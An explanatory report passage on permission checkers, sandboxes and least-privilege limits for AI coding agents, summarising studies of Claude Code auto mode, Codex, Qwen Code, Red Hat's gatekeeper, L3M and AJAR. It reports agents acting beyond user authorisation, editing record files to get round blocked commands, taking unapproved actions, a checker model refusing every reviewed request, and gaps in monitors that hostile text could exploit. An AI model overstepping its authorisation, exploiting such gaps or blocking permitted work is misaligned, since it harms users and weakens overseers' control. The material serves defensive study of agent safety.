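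These volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so they had little time to grow tired, yet those with the best display still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and participants saw at most 18 of them, but those who decided on every action still approved 40% of the out-of-scope ones. Fewer and clearer prompts would therefore prevent some bad approvals but not all.

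The two remedies also depend on each other, because better information takes longer to read. At 33.2 seconds per decision, a session with 300 prompts would take about 2 hours and 46 minutes to review. If a sandbox removed 84% of the prompts, the remaining 48 would take about 27 minutes, which a person might be willing to spend.

For the shop, a useful prompt would tell the employee that the script will delete rows from the live customer table, how many rows, and whether a backup exists. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action. But a harness can display this only if it can find out what the script will do before running it.

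## Can software judge a script from its text?

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to remove a project's old build files and recompile it. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` reads a file named `Makefile`, which contains named lists of commands, or targets. The first half of the agent's command runs the target `clean`, and the second half compiles the project. In one project, the target might be:

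```make
clean:
	rm -rf build/
```

In another project it might be:

```make
clean:
	rm -rf src/ .git/
```

Running `make clean && make` can delete files that the compiler can recreate in one project, and the source code and the project's history in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show the limits of checking a command's text. A checker that receives only the command has the same input in both projects, so if it gives the same answer both times, it must be wrong in one of them.

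The checker could settle this case by reading the `Makefile` too. But a `Makefile` can start a script, which can start a compiled program whose behavior may depend on a settings file or a database.

### Filters on command text

The simplest checkers compare a command with a list of patterns. A filter that blocks any command containing `rm -rf` would approve `make clean` in both projects, because the dangerous text is in another file. It would also block `grep "rm -rf" notes.txt`, which only searches a file for those characters.

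Claude Code uses a more careful filter, which splits a command at joining symbols such as `&&` and checks each part, so a rule that allows the first part doesn't also allow the second. But the shell can change a command after Claude Code checks it. For example, `find` searches for files, but its `-delete` option removes the files it finds. The shell replaces an unquoted asterisk with the names of the files in the folder, so a file named `-delete` could turn a search into a deletion. In Manual mode, Claude Code therefore asks the user before it runs `find` with an unquoted asterisk.

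Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". A rule meant to allow downloads only from `http://github.com/` doesn't match the same site's `https` address, or a command with an option before the address. These mismatches only cause unnecessary prompts, but a broad rule can approve too much. For example, `devbox` starts other programs, so a rule that allows `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, patterns that forbid commands are guardrails against accidents, not security.

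### Why no checker can be right about every script

It is mathematically impossible to build a checker that can determine, for every script, whether that script will delete a file. This holds even if the checker can read everything relevant, including the script, its libraries and every file it uses.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually stop when run on particular data. No procedure can answer this correctly for every program, a result that goes back to the work of the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936. To see why, suppose somebody had written a function `halts(program, data)` that was always right. A programmer could then write:

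```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

This function, `contrary`, takes a program's text and uses `halts` to predict whether the program would stop when given its own text as data. If the answer is yes, `contrary` loops for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When `contrary` is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what `halts` predicts. So `halts` is wrong about `contrary`, and a version of `halts` that is always right can't exist.

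Now suppose somebody had written a function `deletes(script)` that always determined correctly whether running a script would delete a file. For any program and any data, a programmer could write this script:

```python
simulate(program, data)
os.remove("notes.txt")
```

The function `simulate` runs the program in an interpreter that keeps all file changes in memory, so the program can't delete a real file. `simulate` returns when the program stops, even if it stops with an error. The next line then deletes `notes.txt`, which the programmer created beforehand. If the program never stops, Python never reaches that line.

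The script therefore deletes a file if and only if the program halts. Applying `deletes` to this script would determine whether the program halts, for any program and any data. No procedure can do that, so `deletes` can't exist.

The same argument works if the last line sends an email or empties a customer table. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved a general version that covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The limit also applies to language models that check scripts, because they too are procedures that run on a computer.

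A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. But even 125 bytes of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states. If a harness ended every script after ten minutes, a checker could run each script for that long on a copy of the files. That may be a good idea, but it means running the script rather than judging its text.

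The theorem is about all possible scripts, so it doesn't prevent a checker from being right about most of the short ones that agents write. A checker can easily detect that `rm notes.txt` deletes a file. The `make` example is a different problem, because the checker lacks information it could have obtained.

### The cost of refusing whatever might be unsafe

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every script, but it allows one whose only mistakes are refusing harmless scripts. Such a checker could approve a script only if it could prove that the script deletes nothing, and refuse all others. If its information was correct, it would never approve a script that deletes something. A checker that refused every script would also meet this standard, so checkers should also be judged by how much useful work they allow.

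Claude Code follows this approach in places. In Manual mode, it runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, but it prompts the user if it can't fully parse a command. In auto mode, it blocks a command such as `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the conversation doesn't show what the variable contains. The agent can retry the command with the actual path, so a block usually adds one more attempt.

A separate check in Claude Code covers `rm -rf "$VAR"/*`, the pattern that deleted a Steam user's files. The command passes if the agent writes the variable as `${VAR:?}`, the safer form that the Steam script lacked. But the check applies only to `rm` and `rmdir`, so a Python script that deletes the same folders doesn't trigger it.

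Python scripts are much harder to prove safe. To approve `inactive.py`, a strict checker would have to show that the database library deletes nothing and that the query doesn't trigger a stored function that does. The checker would probably refuse the script and send it to the employee, who might approve it without reading it.

Wu, Chen and colleagues measured the cost of caution with 102 pairs of tasks. The request and command were the same in both versions of a task, but the command started a tool that destroyed a protected file in one version and was harmless in the other. The tool was a script, a `Makefile`, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. One language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, checked the commands with different amounts of information:

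| What the checker used | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation as well | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A prediction of the effects, based on the command and the files it refers to, as well | 3.9% | 61.8% |

Without a checker, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, so the predictions prevented most of it. But the checker also blocked more than 60% of the harmless versions, which the researchers attribute to its uncertainty about whether the predictions were right. Few people would tolerate that in ordinary work, where nearly every command is harmless. The researchers' own system, Caper, runs a command in a sandbox and judges its observed effects instead of predicting them.

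### Changes between the check and the run

A checker may read the `Makefile` and correctly approve `make clean`, but the file can change before the command runs, as `package.json` could in the `npm test` example. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 flaws, since repaired, in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In each, the product did something an approval didn't cover. In five of the cases, something changed after the approval. In one, the approved command was `sh ./script.sh`, but the script's contents changed before OpenClaw ran it. In another, a change to `PATH`, the list of folders the shell searches for programs, made the command's name refer to a different program.

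In the other 12 cases nothing changed, but the approval had never matched what the product ran. For instance, the approval display sometimes left out part of the command. These cases came from published security advisories, so they show that such failures happen in real products but not how often they happen.

Data can also change between the check and the run. Suppose a checker finds that a script would delete three test customers. If a colleague imports 40 more matching records before the script runs, it deletes 43. The script could avoid this by deleting the records inside a transaction and undoing the deletion if the number of deleted rows isn't three. Santos-Grueiro proposes a similar but more general remedy, in which the system that makes a change also confirms that the approval is still valid and covers exactly that change. The confirmation and the change happen in one indivisible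 step, so nothing can happen between them.

An agent may not detect such changes on its own. Santos-Grueiro ran 36 trials per model in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed during the task. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When given a notice of what had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one trial and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none.

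### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Even a checker that could predict exactly what a script would delete would still have to determine whether the user wanted the deletion. That depends on the user's request, which a language model is better suited to interpret than a list of patterns. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, first as a research preview for Team customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*).

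Many actions in auto mode never reach the permission checker. Claude Code itself normally approves read-only actions and edits to project files, and it applies the user's permission rules. It ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that approves every Python command. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the checker.

The checker works in two stages, which receive the same material, mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it approves the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reasons about the material and makes the decision.

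Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved, and the output because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the checker worse at judging actions that went too far. But removing them also takes away useful facts. If an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the checker's input doesn't show whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up.

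In the shop's case, the checker could read an added `DELETE` query that an employee who sees only `python3 inactive.py` would miss, because the agent's tool call to save the script contains its text. But the checker doesn't receive the contents of a `Makefile` that was already on disk, even if the agent has read it.

In one test by Wu, Chen and colleagues, a user asked an agent to run `make migrate`, and auto mode allowed it. The target also dropped three database tables. The researchers ran auto mode's checker on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of one of Anthropic's models, so the case is better evidence of what information the checker receives than of how well Claude uses it.

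Anthropic has since given the checker some information about the state of the files. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work in Git, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and gives the checker the result.

The error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 came from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

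| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tool calls) | Unauthorised actions approved (52) | Data transfers approved (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage corrects most of the first stage's false alarms. If a long session sent 300 commands to the checker and all were harmless, the first stage alone would block about 25, and both stages together about one. But the second stage also approves some dangerous actions that the first correctly stopped.

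The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure, but it comes from the smallest set. With only about nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

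When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic announced that the checker had stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment with 1,053 testers. A week later, on 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions of Claude Code extended the default to every plan, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

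### Red Hat's gatekeeper

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, has a different kind of checker. The company offers a server program that lets an AI model investigate problems on a Linux machine. The first release had only a fixed set of read-only tools, which strongly limited what the model could do but made some problems hard to diagnose.

In Red Hat's example, users can't create files even though the disk has 9.7 GB free. The predefined disk tool shows the free space but not the number of free inodes, the records that Linux needs for each file and folder. To find the cause, the model has to run its own command, `df -i`, which shows that the machine has run out of inodes.

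To allow such commands, Red Hat added an optional feature that is still experimental. The model must submit each script with a description of what it does and a flag that marks it as read-only or not. A second model, the gatekeeper, then checks the script. According to RHEL Lightspeed's *Guarded Command Execution*, the documentation for the feature, it considers whether the script:

- matches its description
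- is really read-only, if the flag marks it that way
- follows Red Hat's policy, which forbids downloads except for software from approved sources
- is clear and simple
- contains anything malicious or creates a security weakness.

RHEL Lightspeed's *Script Execution* lists the checker's possible results, including `OK`, `BAD_DESCRIPTION`, `MODIFIES_SYSTEM` and `UNCLEAR`. `UNCLEAR` is a mild form of refusal for scripts the checker can't judge. An agent can often resolve it by writing a simpler script, which is also easier for a person to read.

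An approved script receives a token, which the model must include when asking the server to run the script. If the script changes the system, the server can first ask the user for approval. In the disk example, the model later proposes a script to raise the inode limit and marks it as not read-only, so the user sees a prompt.

This design would help the shop, because a script that contained a `DELETE` query but was described as "List inactive customers" and flagged as read-only would fail two of the checks. But the same model writes the script and the description, so a match between them doesn't show that the user asked for either. The gatekeeper also doesn't receive the files the script uses, so it can't determine what `make clean` will do in a particular project.

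It is still unclear how reliably the gatekeeper makes these judgements. RHEL Lightspeed lists three models that Red Hat has tried in the role, but the score for each is "??". It recommends that administrators who choose a different model run the tests supplied with the software.

### What happens when the user doesn't state the limits

The hardest cases for a permission checker are ordinary actions that affect the wrong thing. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of such cases. It contains 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete old files or delete branches (separate versions of a project's code). The user's general aim is clear, but many requests don't specify exactly which items the agent may act on.

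The researchers used it to test Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026 on 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. One reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which Claude Code doesn't send to the checker. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up, it often edited the file that recorded the items instead. Even among the 160 actions the checker did review, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

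*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) used the benchmark to test the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The researchers recorded what each agent tried to do and what its checker decided. For each task, the benchmark's answer key lists the items the agent may change, and an action that affects anything else is out of scope.

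| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones. The other two checkers blocked a smaller share of out-of-scope actions than of authorised ones. All three differences could be due to chance, so the researchers found no clear evidence that any of the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart. The table is a poor guide to which product is safest, because each checker judged different actions, chosen by its own agent.

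The checkers produced these poor results with very little information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's tools. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent tried to delete somebody else's files, and the checker approved the action.

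A careful colleague might have asked whose files the user meant. A checker could block actions when the limits are unclear, but it would then block many authorised ones too. It can't enforce a rule nobody has given it, so the miss rates partly measure how incomplete the requests were.

Stronger models did not reliably improve the checkers' judgement, which suggests that the misses were not simply due to weak models. In a repeat of the test, Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 actions, and it missed 82 with a stronger model. Qwen Code's misses rose from 25 to 26. Claude Code's fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

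Giving nine models the output of earlier commands and details such as each item's owner didn't reduce their average miss rate either, which stayed at about 60%. Knowing that a file belongs to someone else helps only if the checker also knows that the user wants to delete only their own files.

Stating the limits helped much more. The researchers added a short statement to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex, in the development environment and for one part of the software. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again:

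| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from the earlier table because a checker can return different results for the same input. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs. But that variation is far too small to explain the improvement. The checkers also blocked less while missing less, whereas a stricter checker would normally block more.

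Once the limits were explicit, information about the items became useful. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and the job's owner may appear only in the output of an earlier command. With the limits stated, the nine models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without that output and 4% with it. Claude Code and Qwen Code both withhold this output from their checkers to protect against hostile text, which can also deprive the checkers of the information they need to catch these cancellations.

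Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with stated limits, it correctly gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A user who has said "only my own files" would probably expect the checker to enforce that limit however low the risk.

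The largest benefit came from stating the limits, before the checker was involved. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code did so in only 49%, partly because it often left tasks unfinished.

The researchers took the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. Real users may forget a limit or not know about it, and the researchers didn't test partial or mistaken statements. These results are therefore probably the best that clear instructions can achieve.

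### Two kinds of danger

Anthropic's 89% success rate on dangerous commands seems hard to square with a 54% miss rate on AmPermBench. The tests of auto mode asked different questions:

| Test of auto mode | What it should have stopped | Share it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real actions beyond what employees had authorised | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions that broke limits the request often left unclear | 81% |
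| Anthropic, August 2026 | Plainly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Actions that mostly broke unstated limits | 54% |

The checker's model and rules also changed between some of these tests, so the rows don't show a trend. But the kind of action probably explains most of the difference. Hardly anyone doing a coding task would want a plainly dangerous command, so the checker can recognise one without knowing much about the user. Deleting an old file or cancelling a job is ordinary work, and whether it is allowed depends on whose file or job it is and what the user intended.

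Both kinds of danger could arise in the shop. If the employee asks for a list of inactive customers and the agent tries to drop the customer table, a good checker should detect the mismatch. But if the employee asks the agent to delete old test accounts, some of which a colleague still uses, the command may match the request exactly. The employee could add "only the accounts I created", but the checker would still need to determine who created each one.

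## How can a script be given fewer permissions than its account?

If a script's database role has no permission to delete, a permission checker doesn't have to determine whether the user wanted a deletion. The operating system, an online service or the script's interpreter can impose similar limits. Each limit covers only the actions that pass through the software enforcing it, so a script usually needs more than one.

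### Limits on the laptop

The simplest method is to run the script under another account. An administrator creates an account called `report`, and the employee starts the script with `sudo -u report python3 inactive.py`. The kernel then checks permissions using the new account's number, so the script can't delete the employee's documents or stop the harness. It can still use the network and read any file that is open to everyone. `sudo` normally drops most environment variables, so a database password stored in one won't reach the script unless somebody passes it on purpose.

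A read-only mount attaches a disk or folder at some point in the machine's file tree, and the kernel blocks every write made through it. Normally only an administrator can change the mount. However, a script that can reach the same folder by another path may still be able to write to it.

Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, builds a private file tree for one process. It relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network or the list of running processes. The employee could run:

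```sh
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --ro-bind ~/shop ~/shop --chdir ~/shop \
  --unshare-all python3 inactive.py
```

The private tree starts out empty, and the two `--ro-bind` options add only the system's programs and the shop's project folder, both read-only. The script can't delete or copy the employee's photographs and SSH keys because they aren't in the tree. `--unshare-all` hides the harness from the script and cuts off the network, including the database, so a working setup would have to leave one route to the database. The script still inherits the environment variables unless the command clears them.

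Containers, such as Docker's, use the same kernel features and usually come with their own copy of the system's programs. They share the host's kernel, so they give weaker isolation than a virtual machine, which has its own. A container also protects only the files that the employee leaves out of it. If the employee mounts the whole home folder with write permission, the script can delete everything in it.

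Landlock and seccomp, two other features of the Linux kernel, let a process give up permissions before it runs a script. With Landlock, the process lists the folders it may read or write, and the kernel applies this list on top of the ordinary checks. Newer versions can also restrict network connections by port number but not by address, so a script allowed to use PostgreSQL's default port could contact any server that listens on it. Seccomp filters system calls. It can block every new network connection, but it can't allow one file and forbid another, because the filter receives the memory address of a file's path, not the path itself. Child processes inherit both kinds of limit and can't remove them.

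Deno, which runs scripts in JavaScript and TypeScript, puts the limits in the interpreter. A script gets access to files, the network and environment variables only if the command grants it:

```sh
deno run --allow-env=DATABASE_URL --allow-net=db.shop.example:5432 inactive.ts
```

This is close to what the report needs, although the agent would have to write the script in another language. But the kernel doesn't enforce Deno's limits. If the command also includes `--allow-run`, the script can start other programs, and those have every permission of the account.

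### Limits in the database and other services

None of these tools can separate a query that reads from one that deletes, because both travel over the same connection. PostgreSQL can:

```sql
CREATE ROLE report LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT (name, email, last_login) ON customers TO report;
```

A script that logs in to PostgreSQL as the role `report` can read three columns of one table. By default, every role can also call newly created functions, so the administrator should revoke that permission for any function that changes data using its owner's permissions.

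The script could instead connect to a replica, a second database that copies every change from the main one, usually within seconds. PostgreSQL refuses ordinary changes to data on such a replica, even from a stored function. But the replica has the same roles and passwords as the main database, so if the script has the website's password and can reach the main database, it can connect there too. A replica also can't replace a backup, because it soon copies any deletion.

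Other services can issue credentials that expire quickly and permit only one operation. For example, a cloud storage service can create a link that lets its holder download one file for ten minutes. The shop could run a small service that keeps the database password and gives the script a token that permits only the inactive-customer report. The limit on the operation matters more than the expiry time, because PocketOS lost its storage volume in nine seconds, long before any useful token would have expired.

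Some harnesses keep credentials out of the agent's reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. Docker keeps the login for a sandboxed Cursor agent on the host machine. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder in place of a password, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to hosts the user has chosen. The command never receives the password, so it can't leak it, but it can still use the password for anything those hosts allow, including deletion.

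### The customer report, one limit at a time

Suppose the shop adds these limits to `inactive.py` one after another:

| Limit added | What the script can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Delete the employee's documents, use the employee's keys, stop the harness | Delete customers, read other tables, send data anywhere |
| Role that reads three columns | Change or delete customers, read their orders | Read every customer's name and email address, slow the shop down with a heavy query |
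| Replica | Slow down the main database with a heavy query | Read the same data and send it anywhere |
| Bubblewrap, with a route only to the replica | Upload the list to another site, leave files behind | Read and print every customer's details |
| View of inactive customers | Read other customers' details | Print the inactive customers' details |

A view is a stored query that a role can read like a table. If the script's role can read the view but not the underlying table, the script can access only the customers the employee asked about.

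The script can still disclose those customers' names, because it has to print them. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends it to the model's provider. The agent could then copy the names into a public ticket, using tools outside the script's sandbox. The shop could avoid this by having the script save the list where the employee can open it but the agent can't, and print only the number of customers. Limiting permissions would not correct the list, which still leaves out customers who never logged in.

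### Three losses that narrower permissions could have prevented

The agent that ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` needed to delete three folders inside a project. In an ordinary project sandbox, which allows writing only inside the project, the command would have removed those folders and failed on nearly everything else in the home directory.

A token limited to managing web domains could not have deleted PocketOS's volume. Limiting the token to one environment would have protected production only if PocketOS didn't need to manage domains there.

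The developer who lost a Supabase database wanted the agent to fix problems in the live data, so a read-only role would have blocked the work. But PostgreSQL normally lets only an owner or an administrator drop a table, so Prisma's attempt to wipe the database would probably have failed under a role that could edit rows but owned nothing. Giving the agent a copy of the database to work on would have been safer still.

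### Why narrow permissions are hard to choose

These remedies are easy to see after the loss but harder to see beforehand, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, and other people can compare that list with the app's code. An agent has no fixed code to compare with such a list, and its purpose changes with each request.

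They give the example of a user who tells an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change. The harness could clear the conversation and work out new permissions from the new request, but the agent would forget what it had learned. If the harness keeps the conversation, hostile text that the agent has already read could influence the new permissions.

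In the shop, the right permissions may depend on what the agent discovers. If logins turn out to be in a `sessions` table, a role limited to three columns of `customers` is too narrow, and someone has to extend it. That may be a useful chance to check the request, but it is also another interruption, and a busy administrator may grant access to the whole database instead.

Services can make the problem worse by offering only broad tokens, as in the PocketOS case. Sandboxes can also be unsuited to the task, as in 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Some blocked tests, builds or access to a graphics processor. When a command fails in the sandbox, harnesses often offer to run it again without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn it off altogether.

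The customer report script, for example, would probably fail in Claude Code's sandbox even if the employee had allowed the database's address, because all network traffic has to go through a proxy and Anthropic warns that most database drivers don't use it. Claude may then ask to run the script outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the employee decides, and in auto mode the permission checker does. If the request is approved, the script gets back every permission it had before.

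The employee can turn off these retries, but then the report doesn't run. Claude Code also lets users exempt particular commands from the sandbox. Exempting `python3 *` would let the report run, but Anthropic warns that the agent could then write any Python file and run it outside the sandbox.

### What harnesses restrict by default

Harnesses differ a good deal in how they limit shell commands when the user changes nothing:

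| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands | Where sandboxed commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Project and a temporary folder, once the sandbox is on | New addresses need approval, once the sandbox is on |
| Codex | On | Project and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor | On for commands that can run in it | Project and temporary folders | Blocked until settings open it |
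| Zed | On | Project, except its Git data | Blocked |

The entries for Claude Code and Codex come from Anthropic's documentation in October 2026 and OpenAI's in June. Cursor's documentation describes its sandbox's limits, and Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces the order in which Cursor's Auto-review mode handles commands. The mode runs commands on the user's allowlist immediately, runs others in the sandbox if they can work within its limits, and has a model review the rest. The code editor Zed sandboxes the agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot had sandboxes that users had to turn on, and OpenCode had none.

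Commands can run outside Claude Code's sandbox even when it is turned on. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it by default, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux environment. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead.

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold credentials, and the list of credentials to protect starts empty. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out SSH keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox by changing something outside it.

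Organisations can set stricter limits than the defaults. An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting without its sandbox, and OpenAI publishes a configuration that restricts Codex to its read-only or project-writing modes. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer feature, still in beta, that sets read, write or no access for individual paths. A user could make a project writable but deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords.

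### How users set an agent's permissions

A user who wants permissions different from the defaults has to specify them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems for letting users do this. Twelve reduce the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the request. Eleven state the rules formally, so that software can analyze them. Twelve enforce the rules without relying on a model's judgement. None fully combines all three features, and none includes a proof that its enforcement is correct.

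The last group of twelve includes three systems that ask the user to decide. This avoids a model's errors, but people also make many errors with permission prompts, so the count makes the systems look somewhat better than they are. The review also found that only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Most either asked frequent questions or handed decisions to a model that users could do little to control. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". Claude Cowork offered no way to withdraw access to a folder during a session. These products change quickly and their code is closed, so the details may already be out of date. Jha and colleagues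 found a similar pattern in research on coding agents, where most defences rely on a model's judgement. They list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open problem.

### Giving a program only what it needs

The limits described so far remove permissions that a program would otherwise have. In a capability system, a program starts with no permissions and can use only what it receives. Hardy wanted such a system for the compiler that overwrote the billing records. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents.

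L3M is a harness that researchers at Amazon wrote in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A person first writes a grant, which lists what the agent may use. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. The file token specifies which folders the agent may use, and the network token specifies which hosts. Every function that opens a file or sends a request needs the matching token as an argument. Only one part of L3M can create each kind of token, and code elsewhere that tries to create one doesn't compile.

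L3M doesn't give a web-fetching tool to an agent that lacks network permission, so the model can't get a request through by persuading a checker to allow it. The researchers assume that hostile text has already taken control of the model. They conclude that the model can then do whatever the grant allows, which may still be harmful.

Agents can also write new tools for themselves. For example, an agent that often counts the comments marked "TODO" in a project can write a small Lean program to do it. The program has to declare which kinds of access it uses, and L3M rejects it if it uses any other kind. The program also receives only tokens that the agent already has. A person can therefore see what the program can do from its declaration, without reading the rest of the code.

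L3M lets an agent edit a `Makefile`, but a person has to approve the file before it runs. The approval applies to a hash of the contents, so it lapses if the agent later edits the file, for example to change what `make clean` does.

The customer report would still be hard to run in L3M, because the sandboxed shell has no network access and `inactive.py` couldn't reach the database. L3M has a tool that sends SQL to Redshift, Amazon's database for analysis, but a single permission covers both reading and deleting. L3M classes every such query as irreversible, and by default a second model reviews it. The shop would still want a read-only database role.

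Eisenach and colleagues note that their theorems cover individual checks, such as the rule that a file path can't lead out of the agent's folders, but don't show that a whole session is safe. For example, an agent that can read a secret key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. A user can also give the agent an unrestricted shell, which bypasses most of these protections.

### Measuring the permissions that defences leave open

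A defence can seem better than it is if the agent never tries the harmful actions that the defence would have allowed. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AJAR*, measured this with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents handle banking, messages, travel and office work. In one task, an agent must read a landlord's notice and use a tool that changes scheduled payments to raise the rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The same tool could redirect a different payment to a thief's account, so a defence that checks only the tool's name has to allow both actions or neither.

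Ajar, the researchers' software, starts with the correct steps for each task and generates other actions that the agent could attempt along the way. It checks whether the defence would allow each one, without running an agent. An unnecessary action has a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether anyone can undo it and whether it affects other people or money. The defence's score is the total weight of the unnecessary actions it allows, divided by the total weight of all the unnecessary actions. Suppose there are only two, a harmless read with a weight of 1 and an irreversible payment with a weight of 27. A defence that allows only the read scores 1/28, or about 4%, while one that allows only the payment scores 27/28, or about 96%.

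The researchers tested four research systems and Claude Code's auto mode, and ran the tasks separately to see how many an agent could finish with and without each defence. Claude Sonnet 5 made the defences' decisions in these results:

| Defence | Unnecessary permission left open | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
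| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount open, but agents finished 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. Stricter limits therefore don't have to block more work, and a defence that blocks a lot of work isn't necessarily strict where it matters. The four research systems' scores are too close to rank them.

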